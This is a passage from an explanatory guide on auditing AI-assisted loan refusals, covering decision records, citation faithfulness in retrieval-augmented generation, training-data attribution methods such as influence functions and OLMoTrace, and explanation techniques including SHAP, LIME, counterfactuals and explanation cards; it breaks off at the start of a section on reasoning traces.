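The lender can store a fingerprint of the bank statements instead of a copy. The fingerprint can confirm that the applicant's copy is the one the model read, but nobody can recover the statements from it, so it helps only while somebody still has the original. A fingerprint of simple data can also leak information. There are few plausible numbers of missed payments, so an outsider could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matches, unless the lender attaches a long random number to the data first.

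A lender can delete personal data without breaking a hash chain if it stores only fingerprints in the chain and keeps the data elsewhere. The chain will still show that an entry once existed.

### How missing records show themselves

A lender can find gaps more easily by looking for mismatches between records. A refusal letter may have no stored draft, or a draft may have no stored prompt. The log may give the same model version for a whole year in which the provider announced three updates. If a PROV record contains a score but no activity that generated it, the score must have come from outside the record. Records can also be complete but show no sign of a review, as when an officer signs 40 refusals, each four seconds after the draft appeared.

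The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It also warns against using an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight, because oversight depends on a named reviewer with the authority to intervene.

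The best test is probably to have someone who had no part in the original decision pick a refusal from a year ago and try, using only the records, to reconstruct the inputs, the score, the draft, and what the officer saw and changed. If they have to ask a colleague which prompt was in use that month, the records have a gap that the lender can fix for future decisions. The lender may have to admit to the applicant in the old case that it no longer knows how the decision was made.

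## Tracing an output to documents and training data

A good record shows which documents the language model received, but not which of them affected what it wrote. Source attribution tries to fill this gap by linking an output to the documents or training data that support or influenced it. Support and influence can come apart. Suppose that in the invented case the draft includes the sentence "Debts above 40% of income are a strong warning sign" and cites the lender's lending policy. Someone checking that citation could ask three questions:

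- Support: does the policy contain this claim?
- Use: did the model take the claim from the policy?
- Training: which training data made the model likely to write it?

The lender's policy may well contain the 40% rule even though the model reproduced the rule from the many web pages about lending in its training data. Nobody would notice until the lender raised its limit to 50% and the model kept writing 40%.

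### How references get into an answer

Systems that cite documents often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the loan case, software would split the lending policy into short passages. When a file arrives, a search program picks the few passages that best match it, by shared words or similar meaning, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its draft from the combined text.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) explains that systems can add references at different points. Some write the answer first and then search for a document that supports it. Others retrieve passages before writing the answer but add the references afterwards. In both designs, the references can't describe how the model reached its answer. A model that writes the references along with the answer might cite what it used, but nothing guarantees this.

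### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose document supports the statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Here is an invented draft about the loan file, with six statements and five citations:

| Statement in the draft | Cited document | Does the document support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant earns 32,000 a year | Application form | Yes |
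| She spends 45% of it on debts | Application form | Yes |
| She has been in her job for 8 months | Credit report | No, this is in the application form |
| She has missed two payments | Credit report | Yes |
| Debts above 40% of income are a strong warning sign | Lending policy | Yes |
| She has insufficient savings | None | – |

Four of the five citations are correct, so precision is 80%. Four of the six statements have a supporting citation, so recall is about 67%. The wrong citation lowers both figures, while the missing one lowers only recall. If the draft's only citation were a correct one for the income, precision would be 100% but recall would be about 17%.

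Neither figure reflects how much an error matters. The statement about savings, a false reason for refusing someone a loan, lowers recall by the same amount as the statement about the job, which is true and only needs a different reference.

Several recent tests measured how often the sources cited by AI search and research assistants support the text. The *DeepTRACE* audit (August 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% in three search engines that write answers. Gemini's deep research mode, which runs its own searches and writes a long report, scored 40.3%. *ReportBench* (2025) used academic survey tasks and found that 72.94% of Gemini's cited statements matched their source, compared with 78.87% for OpenAI's research assistant. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), both cited less accurately than Perplexity's assistant. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs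 and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the range in that test as 78% for OpenAI's assistant to 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system scored 65% for citation quality in DRACO, a 2026 test with 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity.

Most of these figures are for products from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gemini's two very different results also suggest that the score depends heavily on the tasks and the scoring method, so a lender would have to measure its own drafts.

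*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced each citation error in multi-agent research assistants to the agent that introduced it. Fixes aimed at those agents raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points.

### Correct citations to documents the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a document to cite for that answer.

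The researchers tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model for RAG, by having it answer questions from Wikipedia passages and cite them. They then took a short statement from an answer, often just a name such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The added words are not evidence, so a model that cited what it had used should have ignored them. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

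The 55% is hard to interpret, because the model might have cited those passages again anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a comparison run that left out the pasted words. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted only citations for the claim in question. When they pasted the words into relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

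Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that had received further training with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully. They acknowledge that a model instructed to answer from the passages might instead cite the altered passage because it does contain the pasted words. The experiment therefore shows that citations can follow matching words, but not that the answers came from training.

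*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this more directly by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and repeating the question. If the model still gave the original value instead of the false one, it had relied on its training rather than the passages. Across six models with up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from training. The rate depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years, perhaps because a wildly wrong date is easier to reject.

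The four largest models attached citations to claims from training about as often as to claims from the passages. Abbas and colleagues then tried a standard automatic checker, a model that tests whether a passage implies a statement, but it separated the two kinds of claim no better than guessing. A lender could therefore verify that every citation supports its statement and still not know which documents the model had used.

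In a loan file, this risk varies by statement. The applicant's income and missed payments are private, so the model almost certainly got them from the file. General claims, such as the 40% warning sign, could easily come from training. The lender can test where that figure came from by changing 40% to 55% in a copy of the policy and generating the draft several times.

### Removing passages to see what changes

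Even if the model read the 45% figure in the file and repeated it correctly, the figure may not have affected the recommendation. One test is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for passage *i* as:

```
score(i) = log p(response | all passages)
         − log p(response | all passages except i)
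```

Suppose the model recommends refusal with probability 0.90 given the whole file, 0.88 without the debts, and 0.50 without the missed payments. If each item's score is the drop in the natural log of that probability when the item is removed, the debts score about 0.02 and the missed payments about 0.59. The recommendation therefore depended mostly on the missed payments, even if the draft discusses the debts at length.

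This method needs a separate run for every passage, and it can miss duplicated information. If the credit report and a bank statement both show the missed payments, removing either one alone may change nothing. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, removes many passages at once:

1. Split the text that the model received into sources, usually single sentences.
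2. Remove a random selection of sources and calculate the probability *p* that the model would still give its original response. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sources were present.
4. Use the weights in that formula as the scores.

```
log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d
```

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if absent, *w*ᵢ is its score, and *b* is a constant. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Some of the random selections leave out both copies of a duplicated fact, so the runs can show the effect of removing both. But the formula adds up separate effects, so it only roughly describes cases where either copy is enough on its own.

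ContextCite can also find the source of a mistake. A support check on "insufficient savings" would find no document that backs the claim, but ContextCite might trace the claim to a passage in the lending policy that mentions savings. That would help the lender fix the problem.

ContextCite is much less useful for telling whether a claim came from a document or from training. When Abbas and colleagues tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the model could have produced the claim without the passage, removing the passage changes little, whichever source the model used. The best methods they tested compared the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages. These averaged 0.79, but Abbas and colleagues concluded that such methods measure what a model had learned, not which source it used.

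Removing a document can also make the file unusual. A loan application with no payment history might look suspicious, so the recommendation could change because the history is missing rather than because of what it contained.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that faithfulness can't be established from inputs and outputs alone, because a model can write the same text whether or not it used a document. The researchers altered a model's internal computations to find the parts that control citing. This method could eventually give better evidence of faithfulness, but it requires full access to the model.

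### Influence functions

To find out whether a training text shaped an answer, a developer could delete the text, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every text would mean training a large model billions of times. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The method comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

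```
I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(θ*, z)
```

In this formula, *z* is a training text, *z′* is the output to explain, and θ* stands for the trained model's internal settings. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text. The calculation, read from right to left, has three steps:

1. ∇*L*(θ*, *z*) is the gradient for the training text. It describes how small changes to each setting would affect the loss on that text, and so how strongly the text pulled on the settings during training.
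2. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final settings. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the pull into an estimate of how far the settings would move without the text.
3. ∇*L*(θ*, *z′*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output.

In an imaginary model with a single setting, if the training text has a gradient of 3, the output has a gradient of 2 and the curvature is 6, the score is 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1. A positive score means that the model would have been less likely to produce the output if it had been trained without the text.

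The formula gives the effect of reducing a text's weight by a tiny amount, which researchers use to approximate the effect of removing the text completely. It assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. The usual corrections make the formula computable but make its result a less accurate estimate of the effect of removing one text. Even an exact result could mislead, because if a thousand web pages state the 40% rule, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, although together they may explain the sentence.

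The Hessian is also too large to calculate. For a model with a billion settings, it would have a billion rows and columns, so researchers approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small models. They removed every training sentence containing a certain feature, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model on the remaining sentences to confirm that it did not learn the feature. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for the original model came from the removed set.

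For one construction ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of the high-scoring sentences were directly relevant. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35% with one set of training data and 26% with Wikipedia. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which texts supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

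Checking the scores also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, even for models with small training sets. Different attribution methods can also attribute the same output to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute, a provider should therefore have to choose its method before seeing the results.

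The invented scorecard has few of these problems. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, and an analyst can refit it in seconds without a group of old loans. To find out whether loans from a recession lowered the applicant's score to 240, the lender can refit the model without them and recalculate the score.

### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by relevance. A sorted index lets it search 3.2 billion documents, totaling 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

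Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence for it. A stock phrase such as "we regret to inform you" will match many letters that had no particular effect on the draft. A text that did affect the draft may not match at all if it gave the 40% rule as "two fifths". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with computer code. Renaming the variables broke longer matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

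Matches may also lie mostly outside the decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Some imbalance is inevitable because a decision takes only a few words. Still, a match in the draft's wording would do little to explain why the model recommended refusal.

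### The AI Act's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

- the types of data, such as text or images, and the approximate amount of each
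- the large public datasets the provider used
- the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10% by volume
- a description of other sources, including licensed data, user data and output from other AI models
- measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

A publisher could use the summary to find out whether a provider had scraped the publisher's website. The summary can't explain why the applicant was refused, because it is the same for everyone and doesn't link any source to any output. Providers don't have to list individual works or the exact mix of sources. The mandatory sections also don't cover documents that a system retrieves while in use, unless the model learns from them. In the invented case, the summary would therefore omit the lending policy and the loan file.

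The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

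### What each method needs

| Question | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document support the statement? | Citation precision and recall | The output and the cited documents |
| Did the model take a value from the documents or from training? | Replacing the value and running the model again | The documents and the ability to rerun the same model version |
| Which passages made the response more likely? | ContextCite | The documents and the model's word probabilities |
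| Which training texts made the output more likely? | Influence functions | The model's internal settings, its training data and a great deal of computing power |
| Which training texts contain the same words? | OLMoTrace | The full training data |
| What kinds of data did the provider use? | AI Act summary | None, since the summary is public |

A lender that rents its language model can check whether the applicant's file supports an output and test the effect of replacing values in the file. It may not be able to run ContextCite. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that this method requires the model's full output probabilities. The lender could estimate the influence of missed payments more roughly by removing them from the file and counting how often the model still recommends refusal in repeated runs. Usually only the provider can trace an output to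 training data.

The lender can store its findings as links in the case's PROV record. It should mark which links come from a test and which are only citations the model wrote, or an investigator may later mistake a citation for evidence that the model used the cited source.

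## Giving reasons for a numerical score

Anyone with the invented lender's table of points can check that the applicant scored 240, but adding up her points doesn't fully explain why the lender refused her. The scorecard gave her some points for each of its four factors, and 60 more from any one of them would have been enough for approval. The factor that counts as the main reason therefore depends on who the lender compares her with.

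### How the comparison changes the main reason

The lender might compare her with applicants who scored just above the pass mark of 300, or with everyone who applied. All the figures here are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 110 | 120 | 10 | 165 | **55** |
| Debt ratio | 60 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 30 |
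| Time in job | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 60 | **30** | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 240 | 305 | 65 | 370 | 130 |

People who barely passed also had low incomes, but they had missed fewer payments. Compared with them, this applicant lost the most points on missed payments. The average applicant scored much higher on income, so when the comparison is with the average, income ranks first and missed payments third. Both rankings are calculated correctly and describe the scorecard accurately.

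US law requires lenders to send the principal reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't settle which comparison they must use to find them. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* describes both comparisons and accepts either, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. According to its introduction, a lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability. So two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give the same applicant different main reasons.

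A notice with four reasons would name all four factors here, so the choice of comparison would hardly matter. It matters when the notice gives fewer reasons or the scorecard has a dozen factors. A lender giving only two reasons would list missed payments and debts under the near-pass comparison, but income and debts under the wider one. Nothing in the second notice would prompt the applicant to check her payment history, even if one of the missed payments was somebody else's.

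The lender then turns each factor into a reason code, a short standard phrase for a main factor behind an unfavourable score. Regulation B's sample form includes "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". This scorecard gives points for income whatever the size of the loan, so the second phrase would introduce a factor that didn't affect the score. The applicant might then reapply for a smaller sum and get the same score.

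### What would have changed the decision

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither of the CFPB's comparisons measures the distance to the pass mark. They also doubt that lenders necessarily use these comparisons. The largest shortfall may have little to do with what the applicant needs to pass, which a counterfactual explanation addresses directly. In the invented scorecard, a record without missed payments earns 80 points instead of 30, and a debt ratio of 35% earns 80 instead of 60.

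| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | Refusal |
| Debt ratio of 35% | 260 | Refusal |
| No missed payments | 290 | Refusal |
| Both | 310 | Approval |

Missed payments are the main reason in the near-pass comparison, but with no missed payments she would still have been 10 points short. Income is the main reason in the wider comparison, but average points for income would have raised her score only to 295. If one of the missed payments was somebody else's, correcting the record would have added at most 50 points, not enough on its own to reverse the refusal.

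Barocas and colleagues think the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes. Principal reasons identify what counted heavily against an applicant, which she may deserve to know even if she can do nothing about it. A counterfactual is advice about her next application. In this case the lender should probably put both in the same letter, because the main reason alone would suggest a remedy that doesn't work.

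The counterfactual still has to be turned into steps the applicant can take. She now spends 14,400 a year on debts, and 35% of her income is 11,200, so she would have to cut her payments by 3,200 a year. She can't undo the missed payments and may have to wait until they no longer count. By then she will have been in her job for longer and may have more points, so she might need to do less than advised. If she moves to a better-paid job in the meantime, she may lose some of her 40 points for time in the job, and the target of 310 leaves only 10 to spare. Barocas and colleagues use nearly the same example to show that a person can seldom change one feature without changing others.

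### Shapley values and SHAP

These sums are easy because the scorecard is additive, meaning that the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. In a model built from gradient-boosted trees, the effect of debt may depend on the applicant's payment history. The model then has no separate set of points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to divide the shortfall among them.

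The usual one comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who had earned them jointly. For a credit model, the players are the features and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline. The share of feature *j* is:

```
φⱼ = Σ  [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]
     (summed over every set S of features that leaves out j)
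```

Here *d* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in score when feature *j* switches from the baseline value to the applicant's. That change can depend on which features have already switched, so the first bracket weights each case to give the average over every possible order of switching.

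Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted this method to explain credit refusals. They take as the baseline an applicant whom the lender would approve. With two features, the method needs only four scores. Suppose that, in a variation on the loan case, a more complicated model agrees with the scorecard about the applicant as she is and about the approved version of her, but differs in between:

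| Debt ratio | Missed payments | Scorecard | Complicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Two | 240 | 240 |
| 35% | Two | 260 | 240 |
| 45% | None | 290 | 250 |
| 35% | None | 310 | 310 |

In the complicated model, the approved version scores 310. Raising its debt ratio to 45% lowers the score by 60, to 250, and adding the two missed payments then lowers it by another 10, to 240. Adding the missed payments first lowers the score by 70, to 240, and raising the debt ratio afterwards changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders attributes 30 of the 70 lost points to debt (the average of 60 and 0) and 40 to missed payments (the average of 10 and 70). For the scorecard, the order makes no difference, and the shares are 20 and 50.

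An applicant who learned that her debts had lowered her score by 30 points would expect to gain 30 by reducing them. In the complicated model, she would gain nothing until her payment record was clean. A Shapley value is an average over combinations of features, most of which don't match her situation, so it doesn't predict the effect of a single change. Günther and colleagues give a medical example in their paper on explanation cards. The Shapley values for age rise across similar patients, but making one of those patients older would lower the predicted risk of heart disease.

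The shares always add up to the whole gap, and two features with identical roles get equal shares, which makes the calculation attractive. But the number of scores it needs doubles with every extra feature, from eight for three features to more than a million for twenty, so practical software uses shortcuts.

### The baseline matters here too

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. It commonly uses the average score across a set of data as its baseline. If the lender ran SHAP on its scorecard with all past applicants as that set, it would get losses of 55, 30, 20 and 25 points, the same as the shortfalls in the wider comparison. With the near-pass group as the set, the losses would be 10, 20, 5 and 30. The choice of data therefore changes the applicant's main reason, and a lender that accepts its software's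 default data may make that choice without noticing.

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a baseline with values at or near the best possible. They suggest that a median might be more reasonable, and also mention using the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant. This last baseline helps the applicant most, but it differs from person to person, which makes the lender's method harder to explain to customers as a group.

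Even "applicants who just passed" can mean different groups. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her biggest disadvantage was the delinquency. The researchers then compared her with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers. Those applicants used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and her heavier use became her biggest disadvantage, although her record and the model had not changed. A lender might struggle to argue that the two comparisons produce "substantially similar" results under Regulation B.

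A reason can also drop down the list when the data split one problem across several features. If a model stored the applicant's payment trouble in two overlapping features, her 30-point shortfall might split into two of 15, and debt, at 20, would come first. To address this, the same paper treats related fields, such as a card's balance, limit and utilisation, as one block.

The faithfulness of a SHAP explanation also depends on how SHAP fills in the features outside *S* when it calculates *v*(*S*). One version draws them at random from the data, regardless of the applicant's other features. Another draws them from people who resemble the applicant in the features in *S*. The second version keeps the files realistic, but it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. If the lender held savings balances that its scorecard ignored, SHAP could still attribute part of a low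 score to low savings, because people with low savings tend to miss payments. The lender would then have a calculation to support "insufficient savings", even though the reason was false. The random version avoids this error but tests the model on implausible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

### LIME and the search for counterfactuals

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation. Górski calls the formula a surrogate, since the lender is explaining a simple model that stands in for the complex one.

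LIME describes how the score behaves near the applicant, but the reasons for a refusal depend on how far she is from the people who passed. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for explaining refusals when that distance is large and a straight-line formula fits badly across it. Small changes to her file may not change the score. If the scorecard treats every debt ratio from 40% to 50% alike, lowering hers from 45% to 44% won't change her score, even though debt affects it.

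Counterfactual methods search for a different outcome instead of measuring importance. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell set out the approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Ideally, the explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the model gives the desired result. For the loan case, the search looks like this:

```
find the file x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′)
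such that score(x′) ≥ 300

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ
```

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how far people typically are from the median for a feature. Dividing by it puts income and months in a job on the same scale. The search needs only the model's outputs, so the lender can run it without understanding or revealing how the model works.

But the distance reflects how much applicants vary, not how hard a change would be. Barocas and colleagues imagine two competing lenders. A year in the job is equivalent to an extra 5,000 in income in one lender's data and 10,000 in the other's. The lenders could give the same person different advice without either asking which change was easier for her. Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer several counterfactuals so that the applicant can choose. Barocas and colleagues see a limit to this, because a competitor with enough counterfactuals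 could reconstruct the model.

They list other assumptions that can fail:

- More may not be better. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job and mark down those with five or more, so an applicant who follows the advice for too long could lose by it.
- The outcome may not be a plain yes or no. Advice that leads to a loan at a high interest rate is useless to somebody who would accept only a low one.
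- The lender may retrain the model before the applicant has finished making the changes.

Wachter and colleagues proposed treating the counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who followed the lender's advice would get the loan even if the lender had since retrained the model. This would make lenders more careful about their advice, but it would also oblige them to lend in a recession on terms they had set in a boom.

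### Disagreement and manipulation

The methods often give conflicting answers for the same model and the same person, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites their work among several studies that found widely different results between methods, and adds that a single method can change its answer when the user changes its settings.

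Methods can give different reasons for the same score without any of them being wrong. The two comparisons for the invented scorecard give different main reasons, and both are accurate. But the applicant gets only one letter, and she can't tell whether another method would have given her a different reason. The lender can find out, and it has an obvious motive to prefer the method that produces the least embarrassing reason.

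A dishonest lender could go further and use a model whose bias doesn't show up on the artificial files an explanation tool creates. According to Popoola and Sheppard's *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Slack and colleagues showed that developers can make both LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

Günther and colleagues (2025) give a small mathematical example of the same weakness. Even when two features always have the same value in real data, SHAP tests files in which they differ. Someone could change the model's behaviour on those impossible files to produce the SHAP values they wanted, without changing any real person's result. Slack and colleagues also showed that developers can train models whose counterfactuals are unstable, so checking one method against another isn't a complete defence.

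### Why complex models are the problem

Most criticism of these methods concerns particular failures. Günther and colleagues make the more basic criticism that even an honest and exact explanation may reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other cases.

Suppose a loan applicant knows what type of model the lender uses and that her score is 240. Many possible models fit those facts, and the lender's explanation rules out some of them. The paper counts the explanation as informative only if it also narrows down how the model could score some group of other applicants. If every pattern of scores that was possible for them before is still possible afterwards, she has learned nothing she could use on another application, including her own next year.

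| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the local slope, which LIME approximates) | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| A counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
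| The nearest counterfactual | – | It is the nearest, even for trees of any depth |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that the applicant's values depend only on the average score and on files that share at least one exact value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can have arbitrarily narrow branches, so it can give any finite list of other applicants any scores without changing her SHAP values. Collecting explanations for more people doesn't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of them.

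The nearest counterfactual avoids this problem because any file closer to the applicant's would also lead to a refusal. Practical search programs rarely guarantee this, because they stop once they find a reasonably close counterfactual.

These results don't show that SHAP values are false, and Günther and colleagues still consider such methods useful for finding bugs or exploring data. The theorems also set a demanding test, which counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models unlikely without ruling them out. A lender is in a better position than the theorems assume, because it has the model and can run another file through it, whereas the applicant has only the letter. A limit on depth doesn't necessarily help much in practice, because a boosted model may add up hundreds of shallow trees, and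 a single tree that gave the same outputs could be very deep.

### Explanation cards

If explanations are informative only for models that behave simply, the provider could check whether its model does so near the applicant and tell her the result. Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards based on this idea in 2026. For a counterfactual, they check whether going further in the recommended direction still works, whether the advice survives changes in other features, and whether similar applicants would get the same advice. They prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if it passes either of the last two checks; passing only the first is not enough.

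Their sample loan card, which advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, covers all three. It warns about a checking account and a change of job, and it states that housing and other loans make no difference and that similar applicants younger than 26.5 would get the same refusal and advice. An applicant who knows that housing is irrelevant can move without worrying about the loan.

For the invented applicant, the lender could write a card like this:

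> You would have passed with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 35%. The advice still holds if you reduce your debts further, or if your points for income and time in job fall by no more than 10 in total. A change of job could reduce them by more than that. The advice assumes that we keep the current scorecard and pass mark.

The lender can write this card from the table of points in a few minutes, provided a lower debt ratio never loses the applicant points. For a complex model, the provider has to search the area around the counterfactual and may find that the advice fails after a tiny change. The provider would then have to state on the card that the explanation is nearly useless, which is better than letting someone save for two years based on it.

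The SHAP card is for professionals and takes more effort to read. In the heart disease example, it plots the SHAP values for age of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, then shows the largest and smallest change in predicted risk when the researchers vary age alone. The plot is a fair guide to what the model does if the band between those two changes is narrow, but the doctor should ignore it if the band is wide.

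The loan card explains a single decision tree, which is a fairly easy case, and Günther and colleagues leave testing whether cards reduce misreadings to future user studies. An applicant also has to trust that the card is true. But its claims are definite enough for an auditor with access to the model to test, unlike a list of important features.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand without an approximate explanation. She reasoned that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be identical to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

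Rudin argued that simpler models need not predict less well on tables of meaningful features, which is what a loan file usually is. Her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. One success in criminal justice doesn't settle the question for lending, where gradient-boosted trees lead the benchmarks. But that lead can be very small, so the ranking doesn't show how much a lender would lose by choosing a simpler model. A lender can measure this by fitting both kinds of model to the same set of its old loans, testing them on later ones, and comparing how many loans that defaulted each would have approved at the same approval rate.

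Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple algorithms because their staff find them easier to work with.

Some models fall between a scorecard and a black box. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so the effect of debt can be nonlinear but can't depend on payment history. Other models allow selected pairs of features to interact. For those, Nair and colleagues derive exact contributions from four calculations per pair, without the approximations that SHAP uses on larger models. A lender can also require that the score never fall as debts go down, which removes one way that advice to an applicant can backfire.

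If a simple model performs about as well as a complex one, a lender probably has no good reason to use the complex one to refuse people credit. If the complex model is much more accurate, the case for the simple one is weaker, because its worse predictions would deny loans to some people who would have repaid them, even if it explained those refusals accurately.

A lender with a readable model still has to choose which comparison to use. The invented scorecard is as readable as such models get, yet the main reason could be missed payments or income, depending on the comparison. Once the lender states which comparison it chose, an auditor can check the reason with a subtraction.

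## Producing reasons and reasoning summaries with a language model

The language model's draft is harder to check than the scorecard because the model generated its reasons as text, and there is no table of points to check them against.

A language model may write a reasoning trace before it answers, and the provider may show users a summary in place of that trace. Anyone can also ask the model to explain the decision afterwards. A lender writing to an applicant it has refused might rely on the trace, the summary or the later explanation, and these can contain different reasons for the same refusal.

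### One refusal in three texts

In the invented case, the lender gives the model the loan file and the lending policy and asks for a recommendation. The model writes its trace first, then the draft. It predicts each word from the text before it, so the trace can affect the draft. A second model may then summarize the trace. If the applicant complains a month later, an employee might paste the file and the refusal into a new conversation and ask why the application failed.

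The wording here is invented too:

| Text | What it might contain |
|---|---|
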